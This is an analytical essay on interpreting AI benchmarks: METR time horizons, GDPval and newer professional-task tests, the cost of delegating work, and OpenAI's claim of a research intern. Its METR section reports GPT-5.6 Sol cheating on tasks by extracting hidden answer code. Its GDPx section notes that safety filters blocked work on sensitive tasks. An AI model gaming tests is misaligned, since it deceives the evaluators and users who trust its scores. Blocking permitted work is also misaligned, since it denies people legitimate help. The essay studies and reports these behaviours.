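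Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and the tasks are split evenly between the two kinds. Its overall success rate drops by 27% over the first hour, but by less than 4% between the ninth hour and the tenth. The agent seems to become more dependable as tasks get longer, although its hazard is constant on each kind of task. By nine hours it fails almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining decline comes from the easy ones, where its success rate falls slowly.

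Zhao proves that a mixture like this can produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The curve for Opus 4.5 is well within that limit, so it can't show whether the risk falls, stays level or rises within a task.

Repeated attempts give some evidence about how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, passing a task four times is as hard as passing one four times as long, so requiring four successes should divide the horizon by four. The actual factor is about 2.3, which suggests that the hazard rises. For five leading models on METR's old tasks, Zhao's test rejects a hazard that is constant or falling on average, but on the newer tasks the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which can't be checked with these data. Zhao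 accepts that the same pattern could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries other reasonable curves on recent models. These curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is almost what Ord predicted. The error that METR corrected in March had also pushed 80% horizons down.

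The correction didn't close the gap, though. On the corrected curve, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The constant-hazard model is still a useful rule of thumb, but for recent AI models it probably overstates what one can safely delegate. The 80% figures are too sensitive to the choice of curve to show how agents fail.

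### Whose hours they are

If METR had timed slower people, every task would look longer and every model's horizon would rise. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees timed the tasks that take under a minute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the results for resting on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR concedes in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

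Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, but only 286 succeeded, and they leave the failures out of the task times. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records a three-hour task. This makes tasks look shorter than they are and understates what models can do.

The researchers left the failures out because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or lacking the expertise for a particular task. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move on to ones where they expected to earn more.

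When the same method is applied to the human participants, their 50% horizon is about an hour and a half, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3 has a longer horizon in the same paper, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, and they are surely right, but it means that "a five-hour horizon" doesn't mean "as reliable as a professional with five hours".

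*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model's success rate with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50%. On METR's existing human data, Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with people. But if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The same model could therefore appear level with people or clearly behind them, depending on how hard the people tried.

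METR's current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it has measured human completion times for only five of them. Researchers estimated the rest, sometimes with an expert's help. By METR's analysis, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours would usually take between two and 32 hours.

Errors in these estimates tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those that somebody overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out failed attempts biases the horizons downward, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

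Time estimates that assume familiarity with the code can be far too low for people new to it. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues gave their contractors four problems from the "under 15 minutes" category, and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about one minute on SWE-bench Verified, based on the benchmark's estimates, and nearly nine minutes on METR's tasks.

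Familiarity makes an even bigger difference in a company's own work. Kwa and colleagues compared how long a few real jobs from one of METR's software projects took the people who maintained it and contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. AI models failed it on every one of about 30 attempts, which is less surprising for a 93-minute task than for a five-minute one. In general, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

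At those ratios, work that takes a newcomer 289 minutes would take a maintainer between 16 minutes and an hour. This is a rough guide at best, because the comparison covers only four small jobs, and a newcomer would have time to learn the code on a longer one. METR also designs its main tasks to need little background knowledge, which should narrow the difference on those tasks. Even so, a software firm should read a five-hour horizon as five hours of a new contractor's time, since its experienced staff could do some of the same work much faster.

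### Few long tasks and a rigid curve

METR's results can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the best models in 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and that the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The post adds that the topics of these tasks are public, so an AI company could train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

Its best example of the curve's rigidity is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model's 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

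A model that improved only on easy tasks could appear to have got worse. When METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR has also checked whether public tasks inflate the models' time horizons. For most models, using only private tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that difference came from four public research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this kind of work. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks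 can affect the estimate.

The shortage of tasks is largely due to cost. In response to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Timing people had already cost over $150,000. The team has always been more confident in the overall trend than in any one model's horizon, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend. That is a fair defence of the original project, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular model can do.

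### Beyond 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as "now nearly saturated", meaning that models failed few of them. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so a model at that level fails very few tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit, so it can't show how far ahead of other models Mythos is.

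In June, METR (2026) ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

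| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underrate Sol, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work that no customer could use. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

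METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. A headline that gave Sol's horizon as 11 hours, or as 270, would have reported METR's figure accurately but omitted its judgment that the figure isn't robust.

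METR doesn't appear to have released a newer set of tasks. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with length. Horizons at higher success rates would also be hard to measure. METR estimates in its note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the marking.

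The meaning of a much longer horizon is also unclear. People rarely spend months on a job without talking to anyone, yet METR's tasks involve no conversation with a manager or colleagues. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR acknowledges in its note that its tasks can't show which of these a three-year horizon would mean.

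## Checking whether the test stands for the profession

METR's tasks leave out managers and colleagues, and every other test leaves something out too. The omissions start to matter when someone moves from what a system did on a test to what it could do in a job. Reporting that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam takes no evidence beyond the exam. Concluding that it could do a lawyer's work takes three more premises:

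1. The test samples the tasks that make up the job.
2. The score reflects the ability that the test aims to measure.
3. The ability carries over to working conditions.

The bar exam is an imperfect test of legal practice. Its multiple-choice questions are unlike the questions clients ask, and a system can pick the right option for the wrong reason. The written exercises come with a file of relevant documents, while a practising lawyer often has to notice that a document is missing and get it from a reluctant client.

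Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its score is taken to show. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* gives a reason to doubt the construct validity of exams. The benchmark has 1,100 questions from finance and law professionals, and its marking scheme deducts points for harmful advice. GPT-5 Pro, the best of the 2025 models tested, scored only 0.39 out of 1 on the harder finance questions and 0.37 on the harder legal ones. Scale AI also found that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, and a multiple-choice exam would give those answers full marks.

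The conclusion depends on all three premises, so doubt about any of them lowers confidence in it. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that the system can do the job.

### Why a pass is better evidence about a person

Licensing exams test a small part of a job, yet a pass is reasonable evidence that a person can learn to do the rest, because exam writers can rely on what they already know about the candidates. Suppose a job requires knowing the law and keeping track of a case for months. If the exam tests only knowledge of the law, but 95% of candidates can keep track of a case, most people who pass can do both.

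The 95% figure comes from experience with people, so it can't be applied to an AI system. On the AGI Score, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hardly any bar candidate has that combination, so the bar exam has never needed to test whether candidates can remember what a client told them last week.

A licence also depends on more than the exam. Most US states require aspiring lawyers to have a law degree and pass a character check, and doctors spend years working under supervision. Passing the exam therefore provides only one piece of the evidence a licensing body normally collects.

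The mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. Exams don't award points for reading thousands of pages in a few minutes, because no human candidate could do it, but that ability may be very useful in a large lawsuit.

Medical researchers have partly moved away from exam questions. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional paperwork, describes newer tests that use simulated appointments, 300 tasks in an electronic health record, and 5,000 conversations marked against doctors' checklists. These tests are closer to a doctor's daily work, although simulated patients are easier to deal with than real patients who are frightened.

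### What exam scores still predict

An exam score can be informative without proving that a system can do the job. Models that know more and reason better should generally do better at work too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported some support for this in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026). Models with higher scores on its general index tended to do better on a new set of office projects, though Google's models did worse than expected from their index scores.

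This is only indirect evidence about exams, because the index includes more than exam questions. According to OpenAI, the index in April was an average of ten tests, including two sets of difficult academic questions but also a version of GDPval.

Exam scores are much less useful for choosing among the strongest models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gives four models' scores on GDPval and two academic tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models on long professional tasks, running them all in the same software.

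| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | GDPval, wins or ties | Agents' Last Exam, tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 41.4% | 84.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 39.8% | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 46.9% | 80.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 44.4% | 67.3% | 14.1% |

The two applied tests rank the models in the same order. The GPT models come last on both academic tests and first on both applied tests. Gemini has the highest score on GPQA Diamond and the lowest, by 13 points, on GDPval.

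GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and the best and worst of these models are about three questions apart. A test on which models score about the same can't predict much. That doesn't explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores are under 50% and still put the models in the wrong order. Four models from three companies are a small sample, and OpenAI designed the test on which its models do best. But Sun and colleagues, whose project was led from the University of California, Berkeley, got the same ranking. An exam is probably good enough to rule out a weak model, but an employer choosing between two strong ones should look at applied tests.

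### How GDPval works

GDPval attempts to test the work itself. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of computer work. The 44 occupations together account for about $3 trillion in earnings a year and include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors, order clerks and private detectives.

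Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, based on their own past work. Fewer than one in ten applicants got to contribute. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product the professional made. Every task had at least three reviewers, and the average was five. The main results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. By the professionals' estimates, half of those would take a professional five hours or more.

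In one task shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for managing reservations at the club's guest houses. One attached file gives the steps, and another has the screenshots.

The professionals who graded the work blind spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

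Two graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement when the other grader had a preference. Graders who picked a winner at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is a modest level of agreement. The results can still be useful, because averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the noise. But random errors by graders push every win rate towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

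In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% wins or ties. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. The poster, from 2026, updates the top score to roughly 74%. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored lower in the same announcement, at 82.3%, so a gap of two or three points between models shouldn't be taken very seriously.

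Some of the improvement may have been fairly easy to get. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instruction got rid of stray black squares that had appeared in half of its PDFs. Clients would prefer documents without the squares, but removing them doesn't make a model better at accounting.

### What GDPval leaves out

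GDPval samples jobs better than an exam does, but it still covers only a small share of the work. Its public tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count as relevant in the US government's occupational database. An occupation qualified as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency, so up to 40% of a job could involve work that GDPval never tests. The benchmark also excludes work that involves proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. In a later version of their abstract, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the contents more narrowly, as "digital knowledge-work tasks".

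Results for a single occupation are especially uncertain. If a model won four of a profession's five public tasks, the 95% range for its true win rate would be about 38% to 96%. The professionals also decided which tasks were representative of their work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that this is hard to do well, even for one's own job.

OpenAI accepts much of this, saying in a statement quoted by CoinGeek that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks" that someone can write down. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that a system could automate a profession end to end, because the tasks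 are so well defined and self-contained.

### Three harder tests from 2026

Other benchmarks published in 2026 also use professional work, but the best scores on them are far lower.

Agents' Last Exam has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already finished, which had taken them days or weeks. In one task, an agent has to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race by tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Agents have up to five hours on a virtual computer with the professional software installed.

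The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. Sun and colleagues divide these tasks into three levels of difficulty, and Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest, 22.7% of the middle group and none of the hardest. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest group as the tasks on which most agents score zero. If they used agents' results to choose that group, the low scores are partly due to how the tasks were chosen.

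AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks in four simulated office projects that last several weeks. An agent has to find what it needs in nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another. Claude Fable 5 led at the launch in June but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

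GDPx came out on 2 November. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built it to improve on GDPval. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and limits each task to eight hours. In the finance example described by Under30CEO, an agent has to search about 2,000 files on a fund's purchase of a snack company. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

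According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking work on sensitive tasks. GPT-6 Astra would have come first if the fields where the filters were active had been excluded. Tamindir adds that the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Like Mercor, these start-ups have a commercial interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn.

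The results for Agents' Last Exam and AA-Briefcase date from June and no longer reflect the best models. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 in November included Agents' Last Exam and an internal second version of GDPval. Artificial Analysis' newer leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, but it ranks models by Elo, a rating based largely on comparisons between them. An employer can't tell from an Elo rating whether the share of fully completed tasks is still 3%.

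### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam, so the gap isn't due to one test being run on better models. The tests differ in at least four ways that affect the result.

| Test | Best result | Context | Length | Scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% (April) | Supplied with the request | Median of five hours for a professional | Graders prefer it or call a tie | One professional's work on each task |
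| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June) | Files and software on a virtual computer | Projects of days or weeks for a professional | Full marks required | No human scores in the main results |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% (June) | Scattered across hundreds of files per task | Part of a project lasting several weeks | Every requirement met | Models compared only with one another |
| GDPx | 12% (November) | About 2,000 files in the finance example | Limit of eight hours for the agent | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others | None in the published rankings |

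GDPval's graders rated 89% of its tasks as well specified. SemiAnalysis objects that the prompts give a model every detail it needs, when gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to look. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled to work out what was missing.

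On AA-Briefcase, the better models met about 55% of the requirements that depended only on the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Having to search for information therefore lowered the share they met by about 15 percentage points. But they also missed nearly half of the requirements that involved no searching, so searching can't explain all their failures.

Win rates on GDPval also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and were highest for tasks that take a professional under two hours. But agents can score low on short tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law that take experienced professionals an average of one to two hours, less than the typical GDPval task. The best agent at its launch in January completed only 24.0% of them on the first attempt. Like AA-Briefcase, it requires agents to navigate a large collection of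 files and use several applications.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers the results further. On Agents' Last Exam, Codex fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tasks but earned an average of 64.7% of the marks on them. Across all three difficulty levels, it passed 24.0% of the tasks and averaged about 42% of the marks. If a task has 20 requirements and a system has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A professional with a 95% chance of meeting each one would do so 36% of the time.

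All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when one error spoils the whole product. Sun and colleagues give no marks for instructions to a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is. Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule in its legal benchmark, where a serious fabrication cancels all credit. But under a pass rate, a slide deck that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores the same as a blank page.

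The human comparison may be the most important difference between GDPval and AA-Briefcase. On GDPval, a model needs only to do as well as one professional did. If the professional met 17 of 20 requirements and the model met 18, the model would probably win, but both would fail under AA-Briefcase's all-or-nothing scoring. GDPval's 84.9% and AA-Briefcase's 3% could therefore describe work of similar quality.

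Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a model that passes 3% or 12% of tasks is below professionals, or by how much. The zeros in law on GDPx could mean that the models made mistakes any competent lawyer would avoid, or that the marking is so strict that most lawyers would score zero too. Having a dozen lawyers attempt the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

### When partial competence pays

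An employer doesn't need a system to match a professional before using it. Suppose a professional would charge *H* to do a task herself. A system's attempt costs *a*, and having her review it costs *r*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, she does the task from scratch. The expected cost of delegating is:

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Delegating costs less than *H* when *p* is greater than (*a* + *r*) / *H*. If the professional costs $200, an attempt $2 and a review $50, delegating saves money when the system succeeds more than 26% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, the expected cost is $2 + $50 + $100, or $152, which saves $48 per task.

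The answer also depends on how a system reaches 50%. The specialist accounting system always does half the tasks correctly and always fails the others. If the firm knows which half the system can do, it can send it only those tasks, and the average cost drops to $126, or to $101 if the firm also stops reviewing that work. The firm can't select tasks this way for the erratic system, but it can retry the ones that fail. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, repeating until one succeeds costs an average of $104. Retrying a failed task with the specialist would waste money because it would fail again.

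The formula holds only if the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose she misses one in ten, and each missed failure costs $2,000. She then catches and redoes 45% of all attempts, which adds an average of $90 per attempt, and the 5% she misses add another $100. The total is $2 + $50 + $90 + $100, or $242, which is more than doing the work without the system. The success rate needed to break even rises from 26% to 61%.

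People make expensive mistakes too, and the case against delegation in the previous example depends on assuming that the professional never does. If her own work also contained a $2,000 mistake 5% of the time, doing the task herself would cost $300. Delegating it would cost $287, including the cost of mistakes she would make when redoing some of the work.

### GDPval's own cost analysis

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula, treating a model's win rate as its chance of success. On average, a professional's work on a public GDPval task costs $361 and takes 404 minutes. Reviewing a model's attempt costs $86 and takes 109 minutes.

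| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, ignoring review and failures | Times cheaper, with review and rework | Times faster, with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. It noted that this figure leaves out human oversight. Once someone has to check GPT-5's work and redo the failures, the saving drops to 15% of the cost and 11% of the time.

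An attempt by GPT-5 costs about 76 cents, so the break-even success rate is (0.76 + 86) / 361, or 24%. GPT-4o's success rate was well below that, so using it would have cost more than doing the work by hand. At GPT-5.5's 84.9% success rate, with the other costs unchanged, delegation is about 2.6 times cheaper than doing the work by hand. Even a model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper, because checking its work would still cost $86, so beyond a certain point faster review saves more money than a better model.

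The attempt itself isn't always so cheap. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task. If its score of 12% were a success rate and a review cost $86, delegating a task would save money only if having a professional do it cost more than about $1,145. This is a rough guide, because GDPx uses continuous scores in some fields, as Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains.

Work that loses to a professional's may still be good enough to use, so a win rate isn't quite the right measure of success here either. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the others acceptable but worse than the professional's work, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's. If that sample is typical, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's work was unfit for use. Counting the other 82% as successes would make delegation 2.4 times cheaper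 instead of 1.18 times.

About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, which the experts defined as harmful or dangerously wrong, such as giving the wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten, and each missed one cost about $30,000 on average, that would cancel GPT-5's whole saving of $54 per task. Mistakes that expensive could happen in a hospital but might never happen in a recreation centre.

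The cost *H* also depends on whether professionals already use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI. These experts took about 23% less time than experts working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of unaided experts. If the same changes applied to the $200 task, the professional would cost $154 and the system's success rate would fall from 50% to 25%. Delegating would then cost about $168, so the firm would do better to leave the task with the professional and let her use AI.

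## Judging claims that a system works like an intern or a junior researcher

The cost of delegating a task is easy to work out when each task stands alone, because it covers only the system's attempt and someone's review. An intern, however, carries experience from one task to the next and asks questions along the way, so to call an AI system an intern is to claim more than success on separate tasks.

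### What the title adds to a list of tasks

Interns learn on the job. In June, a new intern may need two days and a lot of help to run an experiment on the company's computers, but by August she can do it in an afternoon. Her supervisor tolerates the slow start because he expects her to improve. A language model can keep notes and read them later, but its underlying abilities stay the same until its developer trains it further.

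Notes may be a weak substitute for learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game and wrote down lessons as they went. They were no better at it after 30 trials. A board game isn't research, and developers now release new versions every few months, which can bring larger improvements than an intern makes in a summer. But a new version will still lack whatever the supervisor explained earlier unless someone has written it down.

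A good intern also knows when to ask for help. Asking too early wastes her supervisor's time, and asking too late can waste a week of her own. To get the timing right, she has to judge her own work, and Kirgis and colleagues report that leading models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task.

Employers can hold interns responsible for mistakes, and most interns want a good reference. An AI system has no reference to lose, and no test could show that it bears responsibility in this sense, so a claim that it works at an intern's level shouldn't depend on this. The responsibility stays with the supervisor, who has more reason to check the system's work than an intern's.

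A research group that has had interns knows roughly how much of a senior person's time each one takes up. That time largely determines whether an intern is worth having. An agent that does excellent work but interrupts its supervisor every 20 minutes may be worth less than a mediocre student who needs one meeting a day.

A company that claims its system works at the level of an intern should show that the system can complete tasks as long as the ones interns get, raises problems before wasting much work, and takes no more of a supervisor's time than an intern does. If the company wants people to picture a whole summer's internship, it should also show that the system learns.

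### How OpenAI's target changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

The description became more specific in the spring, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI announced in September that it had met the goal, its definition still included tasks of that length but specified that the system works "under human direction".

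The two descriptions may be compatible, because an agent can work autonomously on a task that a person has set. But a reader who remembered "autonomous" from March could easily expect a system that needs less help than the September definition allows.

The definition is stricter than the name suggests in one respect, because a task that takes a skilled researcher three days might take an intern two weeks or be beyond her altogether. It is more lenient in other respects, since it doesn't mention learning, asking for help or the cost of supervision.

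### Measures of use

Most of the figures in OpenAI's post measure how much its staff use agents, not how good the agents are.

| What OpenAI reported | What it measures | How it could rise without better agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Total running time of all agents | Researchers run more agents at once |
| Median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day | Computation, at the prices customers pay | Agents take longer or run on a more expensive model |
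| Record number of experiments per experimenter | Research activity | The company buys more computers |
| Higher success rates from January to July | Tasks that a classifier judged successful | Researchers choose more suitable tasks or help more |

The first figure, 3.1 agent-workdays, is the easiest to misread. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that it means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of helper agents started by other agents. A researcher who ran four agents all day and discarded all their output would still raise the total, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three assistants.

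At $600 a day, an agent's computation costs $150,000 over 250 working days. Although this resembles a salary, it doesn't measure the agent's work, because an agent that made no progress would cost as much as one that made a discovery. Anthropic has published a similar figure. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the list price of the company's own use of Claude overtook its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock, in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude was doing as much work as the staff.

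Heavy use is still some evidence that agents are useful, because busy researchers would probably stop using agents that kept wasting their time. OpenAI also reports changes in how its researchers get help, which come closer to measuring competence. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests in a main internal support channel have fallen too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they have gone instead. Agents have apparently taken over some of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do, which is a useful part of a research engineer's job but far from all of it.

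OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using a list developed by Epoch AI, and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This fits the intern description well, since interns seldom set a laboratory's priorities.

### Measures of competence

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether other agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. The company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

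OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make a large difference to the success rate. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and the agent succeeds on 40 of those, so the reported success rate is 80%. If it succeeded on only 20 of the 50 unclear ones, its true success rate would be 60%. Unclear outcomes may well be more common in research than in routine programming, because an experiment can run perfectly and still not answer the question.

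The classifier might also be wrong. In a study of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, the company had a model sort sessions by type of work and then compared the labels with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The main text of OpenAI's post reports no such check, and verifying that a task succeeded is harder than verifying that some code changed.

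Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise as they learn what agents do well, even if the agents don't improve. But OpenAI says its researchers now delegate longer and more complex tasks, which should lower the rate within a group if the new tasks in that group are the harder ones. Without results on the same tasks at both dates, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the success rate comes from better agents.

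People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and this is the most informative figure. If agents succeeded on 70% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35% of them without help.

Interns need help too, so needing interventions doesn't contradict the claim. But "one or more" interventions could mean a single ten-minute correction or 20 of them, which would take over three hours. A supervisor who can do the whole task in six hours would gladly make one correction, but might not bother delegating a task that needs 20. OpenAI doesn't say how many minutes its researchers spend on each task.

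Supervising AI appears to take considerable time. An internal Anthropic study published in October 2026 found that sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week.

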